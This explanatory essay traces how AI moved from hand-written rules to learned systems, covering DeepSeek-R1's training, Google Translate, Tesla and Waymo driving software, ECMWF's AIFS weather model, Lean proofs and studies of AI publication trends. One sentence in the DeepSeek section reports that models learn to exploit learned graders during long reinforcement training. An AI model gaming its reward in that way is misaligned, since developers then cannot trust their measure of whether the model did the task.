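DeepSeek skipped the demonstrations, but the underlying model had already learned by imitation from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, with a good deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained many examples of reasoning, including answers written by OpenAI's models that people had posted online. Pretraining also made the rewards possible, because a network with random weights would produce gibberish and practically never earn one. A model that solves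 a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models, because the number of possible answers is enormous and an untrained model almost never finds a good one. Go does not have this problem, since even two players making random moves produce a winner.

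R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. So DeepSeek built a second model, R1, from the same pretrained model, alternating between training on examples and reinforcement learning.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
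| R1, first version | A few thousand example conversations | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1, second version | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, third version | More examples, on reasoning and other subjects | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero did almost as well as the final model in mathematics. The examples helped much more with following instructions and giving answers in a form people like. This is probably because a program can check a sum, but what counts as a clear or polite answer depends on people.

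### What reinforcement learning adds to pretraining

The stages differ greatly in how much material people have to supply. For Olmo 3, an open language model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text but only about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. So few prompts are enough possibly because the pretrained model can already solve the problems and only needs to do so more reliably.

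*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small pretrained model and a version further trained with reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, the pretrained model got 10.0% of its answers right and the further-trained model 19.3%. The researchers then had the pretrained model generate answers, but used the further-trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", as the further-trained model always did, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

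The pretrained model evidently had most of the necessary mathematics. But changing 4% of the tokens is significant, because each one affects everything written after it, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the pretrained model's own. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" worked less well, so the further-trained model had learned something about when to change its approach.

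Researchers also test for new ability by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the pretrained model should match the reinforcement-trained one when given enough tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study that found this pattern. Standard reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single try, but it did not widen the range of problems the model could solve with many tries, and sometimes narrowed it. The model at first earns no rewards on the problems that most require new reasoning, so it cannot learn from them.

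One weakness of such tests on ordinary language models is that nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models entirely on artificial arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 steps to solve. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range made the models more reliable but did not increase the number they could solve within 128 tries. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, gave them new ability, even on problems of up to 20 steps.

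The models also needed some exposure to a subject before reinforcement learning could help. When simple problems set in a particular kind of story made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to those stories. At 1%, it worked even on the hardest problems. This somewhat weakens LeCun's objection about the long tail, since a system may need only a little experience of a subject rather than an example of every question.

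Shen and colleagues found a similar mixture in chess. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Models that predicted human moves better before the puzzle training performed better after it. For the smallest of the four main models, the best share of computing to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total amount of computing grew.

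AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so chess does not require imitation. But in Shen and colleagues' puzzles, the model got a reward only if every move was correct, which hardly ever happens early in training. Whether a system needs to start from human examples seems to depend less on the subject than on how often it can earn a reward early in training.

All of these experiments used much smaller models and far less reinforcement learning than the best commercial systems, so they are better evidence of how the training stages interact than of the limits of reinforcement learning.

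### Imitation or experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton argued in their 2025 essay "Era of Experience" that AI systems would increasingly learn from the results of their own actions, and that this experience would matter more than human data. Human data contains only what people already know, but an agent that tries things out can discover something new, as AlphaGo Zero did when it found unfamiliar corner sequences.

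Sutton is harsher about language models. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he objected that they learn to mimic what people say instead of finding out what happens in the world, and he said that supervised learning does not happen in nature. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, as "The Bitter Lesson" recommends, but they also depend on human knowledge, which it warns against.

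In *The New Associationism* (2026), the philosopher Rothschild gives supervised learning most of the credit for recent AI, defining it broadly as adjusting a system by comparing each of its outputs with a target from any source. In language modelling, the target comes from the text. To make an image generator, engineers add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise. In a game, where the only real feedback is a win or a loss at the end, the program can learn to predict how promising each position is by using its own later estimates as targets. Rothschild argues that the breakthrough was finding ways to turn such different problems into supervised learning, and that faster chips and more data would have achieved little without this.

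Rothschild grants that nature does not provide labelled examples, but suggests that brains may construct something similar. What happens next shows whether a prediction was right, and dopamine signals in mammals closely match the prediction errors in one of Sutton's own methods.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Rothschild describes how a system adjusts its weights, while Sutton is mainly concerned with where its targets come from. Both can count AlphaGo Zero as a success, since it learned by matching targets, as Rothschild says, and none of those targets came from people.

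*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mathematically connects a kind of reinforcement learning to next-token training. Let P be the probability that a model answers a question correctly. The change in the model's parameters that increases ln(P) fastest is the average, over the model's own correct answers, of the change that would make each of those answers more likely. This kind of reinforcement learning is therefore next-token training on the model's own successes. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 4 and each wrong one gets 0. The same program can therefore train on human text and the model's successes together. In the paper's tests on small models, the best mixtures beat separate stages on reasoning puzzles, and mixing the data earlier helped the model keep its general abilities.

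Learning from experience still differs from imitating a fixed body of human text, because a model's own successes can improve as the model does. Silver and Sutton are therefore right that the source of the examples affects how far a system can go. Their argument is weaker as a criticism of pretraining, because a language model must have some successes before it can learn from them, and so far human text has been the practical way to get them.

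LeCun disagrees with the language-model approach for another reason. He accepts learning by prediction, but thinks a system should predict an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every detail. Predicting text works because the number of possible next words is limited, whereas nobody can list the possible next frames of a video and assign them useful probabilities. He wants systems to learn a model of the world that they can use to plan actions in unfamiliar situations. His proposal would also replace hand-written knowledge with learning, so the dispute is about what systems should learn from and predict.

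Learning from experience requires a reward, and in Go that reward is winning, which is what people want. Nobody has an exact rule for scoring an essay, so developers often train another model to do it. Guo and colleagues found that models learn to exploit such graders during long training, so they used written rules to mark mathematics and code. For other requests, they trained a helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

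## Products and services that switched to learned systems

AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were research projects that no customers depended on. An organisation replacing a working product also has to consider the new system's speed, its running costs and the mistakes users will notice. Google and Tesla nevertheless replaced working designs with more thoroughly learned ones, and Europe's main weather forecasting centre began running a learned model beside its old one.

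### Translation at Google

Google Translate once relied on software licensed from Systran, which applied vocabularies and grammar rules that linguists had written. Och (2006), in *Statistical machine translation live*, noted that such systems required a lot of work from linguists. His team at Google instead gave a computer billions of words of text, including documents with human translations, and had it learn how the languages correspond. Google had replaced Systran's rules with these statistical models by October 2007, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). Och said that Google could not build a system for a language without human-translated documents.

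The better-known switch, in 2016, replaced one learned system with another. The old phrase-based system cut a sentence into words and short phrases, translated them largely independently, and passed them through many components that engineers had tuned more or less separately. The new system was a single large network. One part, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers. Another part, the decoder, writes the translation one piece of a word at a time, drawing each time on the most relevant parts of the source. It gives a whole translation this probability:

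P(translation given source) = P(piece 1 given source) × P(piece 2 given source and piece 1) × …

Training raises this probability for translations that people have written, so the network learns by imitation.

Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, wrote that the advantage of neural machine translation was that it "requires fewer engineering design choices", but that earlier neural systems had not been fast or accurate enough for Google Translate. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, reported that better algorithms and Google's own chips cut the time to translate a sentence from 10 seconds to 0.2 in two months. The team had expected the launch to take three years, but it took 13.5 months. For English to French, a week of training used only 15% of the available sentence pairs, so the team was short of computing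 power rather than data.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), people fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences per language pair on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translation | Old system | New system | Human translators | Gap to humans closed | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
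| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

Google announced that the new system had reduced translation errors by about 60%, meaning that it had closed about 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators. Measured against a perfect score, the reduction was between a quarter and a half. This was still a large improvement for a single update, and it appeared in every language pair. However, Google ran the test itself, and the raters judged single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, which are easier to translate than whole documents.

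Switching to a neural network did not by itself guarantee better translations. On a public English-to-French test, an earlier six-layer network scored 31.5 on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. A phrase-based system scored 37.0, and Google's network averaged 38.95. Google's network differed from the earlier one in depth, in how it handled rare words and in several other respects, so the gain can't be attributed to any single change.

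Wu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward based on overlap with human translations. This raised the BLEU score of a group of eight networks from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings fell from 4.46 to 4.44. Although benchmarks influenced the project, Google went by the human ratings here and left this step out of its tests on production data.

The new system made some odd mistakes. Schuster's examples include "5 days ago" turning into "6 days ago" in Korean, and "xxx" becoming the Chinese for "Oxford dictionary". Engineers could have corrected the entry in a phrase table, but a network has no such entry. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* reports that Google brought its general-purpose Gemini models into Translate in December 2025. Google said that they are better at translating idioms such as "stealing my thunder", which a literal translation gets wrong.

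### Tesla and Waymo

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires human supervision, had long used neural networks to interpret camera images but relied on hand-written code for many driving decisions. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city-street driving with a single network trained on millions of video clips. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk recounts how a Tesla engineer convinced Musk of the idea by comparing it to ChatGPT. The car would learn to choose its path from what people had done in similar situations rather than from rules.

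Tesla's switch from hand-written code to a network that copies human drivers made it harder to correct how its cars behaved at stop signs. The old code had a setting that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs, and Tesla switched it off after American regulators objected in 2022. The network has no such setting and has to learn from examples of full stops. Musk said while demonstrating the new version in 2023 that drivers rarely come to a full stop, so Tesla had to look for clips of those who did.

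Tesla did not publish a controlled comparison of the old and new versions. Its crash rates per mile are for cars with a driver ready to take over, so they measure the software and the driver together. In October 2025, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane.

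Waymo, which carries passengers without a driver, also depends heavily on learned networks, but it adds laser and radar sensors, detailed maps of each city, and separate checks on the path the networks propose. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, though the company has to report its crashes to the regulator. The averages also hide specific weaknesses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, even though the law against doing so is easy to state as a rule.

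Waymo has better evidence of safety than Tesla, but this does not prove that its mixture of learned and engineered parts is the reason. Its cars also carry more sensors than Teslas and operate only in areas the company has prepared. A fair test would put both kinds of software in the same car on the same streets, but neither company has a commercial reason to run such a test.

### Weather forecasting

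Physicists can write down the equations that govern the atmosphere, whereas nobody could write rules for recognising a face. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has built its forecasts on such equations for decades. ECMWF (2025) announced that from 25 February of that year a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), would run beside its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

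A forecast starts with data assimilation, which combines an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, buoys and other sources to produce an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. A model then predicts how the atmosphere will change. AIFS replaces only the second step, and both systems start from the same analysis.

In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. They first train it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2022. They then feed each forecast back in as input, up to 72 hours ahead, and continue training so that the network learns to handle its own errors. Training takes about three days. The trained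 network produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single graphics chip.

| | IFS | AIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting step | Physical equations | Network trained on past weather |
| Starting point | Physics-based analysis | The same analysis |
| Grid spacing | 9 km | About 30 km |
| Energy per forecast | About 1,000 times as much | Much less |
| Errors in the medium range | Higher for most variables | 5–15% lower for most variables |
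| Tropical cyclones | Worse at location and track | Better at both, but tends to under-predict intensity |

The error figures come from ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, which also calls IFS "indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts. ECMWF listed the benefits of AIFS as accuracy, speed and lower energy use. Competition probably also influenced the decision to build it. *AIFS* (2024), the centre's first paper on the system, reports that ECMWF made that decision after models from Google, Huawei and NVIDIA had outperformed physics-based models on many standard scores.

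Forecasters adopted learning even though they had a theory, so the simple explanation that fields switched because they lacked one cannot be right. Kambhampati criticizes the use of learning where a theory already exists, but here it improved the results. The laws of physics are known, but no computer can apply them to every gust and cloud. IFS has to approximate anything much smaller than its grid, including the rising air that causes thunderstorms. AlphaFold 2 filled a similar gap in protein folding, between the known physics and what computers could calculate from it.

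### What the learned forecast owes to physics

AIFS was trained on ERA5, a dataset that uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. Decades of written theory therefore shaped its training data, much as Stockfish's old evaluation shaped the network that replaced it. Every operational forecast also needs a fresh analysis, which is an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. ECMWF (2026) told users that AIFS still had a "hard dependency" on physics-based data assimilation.

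That dependency caused trouble in 2026, when ECMWF was preparing an upgrade to IFS that improved its treatment of the ocean and sea ice and produced more accurate analyses. When researchers started AIFS from these better analyses, its forecasts got significantly worse, because the network had adapted to the old ones. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on five months of the new data alone did not work well, but mixing that data with older analyses did. Errors in Arctic surface temperature still rose by as much as 30% when the researchers compared each version with its own analyses, though the losses were less evident against observations. AIFS still needed maintenance, but this meant retraining the network instead of editing rules.

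ECMWF is also testing networks that predict future observations directly from past ones, without an analysis. In its 2026 presentation, it called these independent systems "not yet operationally proven". If they succeed, forecasting will depend much less on written physics, although people will still have used physics to design the instruments.

### Weather that has never happened before

Physics-based forecasts should have their greatest advantage over AI models in conditions outside the models' training data, because the equations of physics still apply when temperatures break records. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that several AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. ECMWF's physics-based forecast did better.

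Other researchers think the comparison was unfair, because those AI models made single forecasts and were trained to minimise squared error. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, a forecast of 35 has an expected squared error of 25, while a forecast of 40 has one of 50. Training therefore pushes the model towards 35, even if it has learned that 40 is quite possible. A physics-based model simulates one possible course of events, so it will sometimes forecast 40.

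*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and physics-based ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, 39–45% of heat records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the share was 9–17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, so most of its misses came from too narrow a range of forecasts. The AI models still did better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also penalise false alarms.

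Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, looked at temperatures and winds well beyond earlier records. Four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold in almost every comparison, but their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme. Both teams tested only one year. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking depends strongly on the metric, because some metrics penalise missed events more heavily and others penalise false alarms more heavily. It also found that the physics-based and AI models it tested contained similar amounts of information about extremes.

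The results suggest that learned models do not necessarily fail when the weather goes beyond their records. One likely reason is that when one place sets a heat record, the network may already have trained on similar heat elsewhere. But a public forecasting service has good reason to keep both its learned and physics-based systems while the evidence for wind is weaker and the learned system still needs the physical analysis.

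ECMWF provides the most reliable evidence of the organisations here. It published charts showing where its new model got worse, and outsiders can test AIFS because its weights are public. Google and Tesla choose which comparisons to release, and companies have little reason to announce that they tried a learned system and dropped it, so successful replacements are overrepresented in this kind of evidence.

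### Rules put back into learned systems

Many companies never removed their written rules, which survived the expert-system boom as "business logic". ECMWF removed most of them from its forecasting step and then put a few back. The first version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall. It also sometimes predicted more convective rain, the kind that falls in showers and thunderstorms, than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues added rules to the network's output:

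total rain = max(0, raw output)

convective rain = a fraction between 0 and 1 × total rain

Forecasters could already remove negative rainfall values after a forecast was made. Building the limits into training helped more, because on a dry day the network no longer had to produce exactly zero. It could produce any negative number, which the limits turned into zero. The new version could forecast rain a day further ahead than the old version with about the same accuracy. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers retrained it without the limit on total rain, using otherwise the same data and training schedule.

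Pronunciation varies, and BBN's hand-written pronunciation rules had made its speech recogniser worse. By contrast, the rule that rainfall can't be negative has no exceptions for a network to learn.

Language models also use written procedures by calling ordinary programs. A model asked for 4,817 × 3,962 can write the multiplication as a line of code, have a computer run it, and use the result, 19,084,954, in its answer. Luyu Gao and colleagues tested this approach with one model in 2022. When the model worked through school word problems in text, it got about 66% right, but only 23% after the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones. When it wrote a program for each problem and a computer did the arithmetic, it got 72% of the original problems right and about 61% of those with larger numbers. In text, the model had set up many of the larger-number problems correctly but got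 the arithmetic wrong. Later models are much better at arithmetic, but a calculator still uses less computation and is more reliable.

### Checking proofs

Mathematical proofs are a harder case, because one bad step invalidates an otherwise plausible argument. Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Given a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from written rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or a neural network found the proof, and by whatever method.

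This also gives a learning system an exact reward, as in Go. Avigad describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used reinforcement learning on top of Lean and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof used the written rules to learn as well as to check its final answers.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The formal version lets experts trust the conclusion before they have absorbed the unfamiliar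 argument. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

### Hybrids, or rules as an interface

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs both learning and explicit symbols. In his view, networks recognise patterns well but are unreliable at applying a general rule to unfamiliar cases, which a few lines of code can do perfectly. He proposed hybrids in which a network handles perception and language while symbolic parts store facts and reason about them. In 2025 he cited language models that run code as evidence that the industry had come to accept his view without admitting it. Other supporters of hybrids cite AlphaProof, or AlphaGo's combination of networks with a hand-written search.

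If a hybrid is any learned system with a symbolic part, the cases above support Marcus's position. AIFS has explicit limits on the rainfall it forecasts, AlphaProof uses Lean, and chatbots use calculators. But a programming language contains no knowledge of the problem being solved, so a model that writes its own programs fits Sutton's preference for general methods and Marcus's position equally well. Marcus also wants systems to have a large store of explicit knowledge about the world, and these products offer little evidence that developers need to write one.

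In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sun, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, expects symbolic methods to take on a different role. Sun observes that every model of the world leaves things out. When computers were small, models had to be very simple, and explicit reasoning made up for what was missing. Richer models leave out less, so they need less reasoning afterwards.

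Sun's main example is a traffic light, which reduces a crowded junction to one of three colours because a driver can't follow every car. Self-driving cars that shared detailed information about the junction could do without the light, but pedestrians and the city officials who write traffic law could not. Symbols would therefore become mainly an interface for people to tell AI systems what to do and check that they have done it. Sun applies the same reasoning to safety requirements, explanations and regulation.

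Sun gives no experimental evidence for his argument, and its first step has a weakness. He says that reasoning compensates for missing information, but also that no amount of reasoning can recover what a model never represented. Go is a clear counterexample to the first claim. The board shows all the information, yet AlphaGo Zero's network played far better when it searched ahead than when it chose a move directly. Search and reasoning also work out the consequences of information already there, and a richer model would still need them for that.

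His forecast about people is more convincing. Mathematicians can state a result in Lean and trust it without understanding how the network found the proof. But the written rules also helped the systems themselves, since Lean was part of AlphaProof's training and the limits on rainfall made AIFS more accurate.

A year earlier, Avigad had considered a similar defence of mathematics and found it too modest. He imagines a mayor who asks ChatGPT to design a bridge. Precise specifications would help the mayor say what the town wants, and engineers could check the calculations. But the town may not yet know what it wants. To decide, people have to use numbers and explicit reasoning to weigh the cost against the traffic, the effect on the river and the interests of those who live beside it. On this view, people also need written concepts to decide what to ask for, and would still need them if an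 AI could build any bridge without error.

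## What publication records, interviews and surveys show

Google, Tesla and ECMWF each made a decision about one product, while AI research changed through many thousands of smaller decisions about which method to use in the next paper. Several teams have counted those papers, and others have asked researchers what they did and why.

### Counting papers

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, compared neural networks with symbolic AI by searching Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. They collected 106,278 "connectionist" publications, meaning work on neural networks, and 65,522 "symbolic" ones. For each period they calculated:

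ratio = (cited connectionist publications / all publications) / (cited symbolic publications / all publications)

The total number of publications cancels out, so the ratio is above 1 whenever the connectionist count is larger. The ratio uses cited publications, so it measures academic influence, which can differ from the number of people working on an approach.

The article's French version, *La revanche des neurones*, describes the curve from 1935 to 2005. Neural networks led in the early years, before anyone used the name "artificial intelligence". Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. Neural networks clearly led again from the mid-1990s, more than fifteen years before AlexNet.

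That is surprisingly early, since many AI researchers were losing interest in neural networks in the late 1990s. The search terms probably explain much of the difference. Web of Science covers every science, so the connectionist search also finds papers by engineers and chemists who fitted an "artificial neural network" to their own measurements. Neither search includes hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks or support vector machines. Jelinek's kind of speech recognition therefore counts for neither side, although statistical methods like his replaced many rule-based ones in the 1990s. The symbolic search omits constraint solving, an active area of research, but includes "minimax" and "lisp", which can also match papers on statistics and speech impediments.

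Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, counted words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of arXiv, an open online archive, from 1993 to November 2018. Among the hundred most common words, those connected with written knowledge, such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule", declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most. Hao dates the move away from knowledge-based systems to the early 2000s and the rise of neural networks to the early 2010s.

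A topic's share of papers can fall even as the number of papers about it rises. Suppose an archive receives 200 papers in one year, 100 of them about logic, and 3,000 papers ten years later, 300 of them about logic. The number of logic papers has tripled, but their share has dropped from 50% to 10%. Hao attributes the observed decline to the cost of encoding so many rules. That fits the history of XCON, but a word count cannot test it. The rise of "performance" suggests that more authors were reporting measured results. It is better evidence about motives, because the word is not tied to any one method.

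Koch and Peterson searched about 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues, for terms connected with five approaches to AI. They then estimated the rate of publication on each approach and when it changed. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013. Work on the other methods stayed roughly level, so its share shrank as the field grew quickly. Most of the 14 venues specialise in vision, language, machine learning or web research. Symbolic research published at specialist conferences on planning or logic would not appear in the count.

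Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, wanted to know how varied the work was. A program sorted the words in AI abstracts into 750 topics, of which they dropped 193 as uninformative. One of their measures of concentration adds up the squares of the topics' shares:

concentration = share₁² + share₂² + share₃² + …

Ten topics with 10% each give 0.1, while one topic with 91% and nine with 1% each give 0.83. Another measure also accounts for how different the topics are, so two kinds of image recognition add less variety than image recognition and theorem proving.

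On both measures, the variety of AI research grew strongly after 2012 and stopped growing in 2017. Variety probably grew even as deep learning took over because the topics describe subjects as well as methods. Papers on tumours, translation and privacy fall under three different topics even if they all use the same kind of network.

| Count | Material | What it follows | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
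| Cardon and colleagues | 106,278 and 65,522 publications | Influence of neural networks and symbolic AI | Mid-1990s |
| Hao | 16,625 abstracts | Words | Early 2000s for rules, early 2010s for neural networks |
| Koch and Peterson | 90,000 papers | Five approaches to AI | 2013 |
| Klinger and colleagues | AI papers up to August 2020 | Variety of topics | Growth after 2012, none from 2017 |

The dates differ by almost twenty years because the teams counted different things. Together they fit the two changes that the history of speech and vision research suggests, a move from rules to statistics around the 1990s and a move to deep networks from 2013. Such dates are most useful for ruling out causes. ImageNet and general-purpose graphics chips arrived too late to explain the first change. They came just before the second, but so did the first big company laboratories for deep learning, and the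 counts cannot separate their effects.

### How DARPA's benchmarks changed the field

Koch and Peterson give the most detailed account of what caused the shift. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA officials, inventors of learning methods at Bell Labs and BBN, and researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple. They also read archives such as Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford.

Their account begins in a period when hardly anyone measured results. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's early computing programme, preferred to "fund people, not projects", and in 1963 the agency gave MIT a grant of $2.2 million. Cardon and colleagues cite a calculation that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research funds from ARPA and the US Air Force between 1964 and 1974. Even in the 1980s, DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work,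 so they watched how confidently a researcher spoke and how the other grant-holders in the room reacted. Feigenbaum recalled that DARPA staff wrote the military justifications for his group's proposals themselves, because the researchers knew so little about the military.

The researchers had no agreed way to judge one another's work. John McCarthy at Stanford thought intelligence worked by logic. Marvin Minsky at MIT thought it emerged from many simple parts interacting, and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon tried to imitate how people solve problems. They demonstrated their programs on small artificial puzzles, and success on these rarely carried over to larger problems.

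In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA official with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest that would show immediately what the agency was getting for its money. Charles Wayne organised the first one in 1987. DARPA chose the task and the score, the winner received the grant, and every entrant had to share its methods. One speech researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade, but people took part because money was scarce. They could now compare their programs without first settling what intelligence was.

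Accuracy took longer to displace other aims. As a journal editor, Pat Langley asked authors for theory and psychology as well as test results. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from few examples could look good even if another method was more accurate with more examples. Later papers mostly replaced the curve with a table that printed the best score in bold. A leading score gradually became almost a requirement for publication at the main conferences. The safest plan for a young researcher was then to make a small improvement to the best existing method.

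After 2012, larger networks trained on more data kept scoring better, and companies had the most data and computers. Google had started its Google Brain laboratory in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start a laboratory. According to Koch and Peterson, the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

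The archives make the first part of this account convincing. DARPA officials asked for measurable results before anyone knew which method would produce them, so the success of learned systems cannot have caused their decision. Symbolic AI had earlier received most of DARPA's money for years and still lost its lead, so funding alone did not decide which method won.

The later steps are harder to establish. IBM's speech group had chosen statistics in the 1970s without a DARPA contest. Benchmarks had also spread through language and vision research well before 2012, and for most of that time several kinds of learned system did about equally well on them. Something other than benchmarks must explain why neural networks pulled ahead, and Koch and Peterson accept that it was the arrival of large datasets and graphics chips. Benchmarks then showed researchers the lead and gave them a career reason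 to switch to neural networks. This would help explain why the number of deep-learning papers jumped so soon after a single contest.

A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that benchmarks and large networks reinforce each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which suits large networks. Large networks are hard to understand, so reviewers struggle to judge them by anything except accuracy, which makes benchmarks more important. This loop is plausible but hard to test, because companies that simply wanted more accurate products would have produced much the same pattern.

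The evidence that companies narrowed the field is mixed. Klinger and colleagues found that companies accounted for about 10% of contributions to AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors covered a narrower range of topics on every measure they used. Companies concentrated on topics such as advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics chips, while universities did more work on health, law and ethics.

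When the researchers compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each one published, the difference became less certain. Companies were narrower in 15 of the 18 estimates, but only five were statistically significant. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, as were Google and Microsoft. This may be because leading universities and companies exchange staff and compete for the same results.

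### What researchers remember

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The interviewees described a cycle that begins when an important paper appears and researchers rush to apply its method to one task after another, which is quick and usually works. When the easy gains run out, researchers study the method's flaws and look for alternatives, until one succeeds and the rush starts again. Gururaja and colleagues call the two phases exploiting and exploring. One interviewee saw the same pattern in computer vision after AlexNet, when every other paper seemed to adapt an ImageNet network to a new dataset.

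Researchers disagreed about whether building ever larger models was exploitation or exploration. Some called it exploitation, since anyone with enough chips could do it and expect an improvement. A minority thought it was exploration, because large models had shown unexpected abilities and were much harder to train than outsiders realised.

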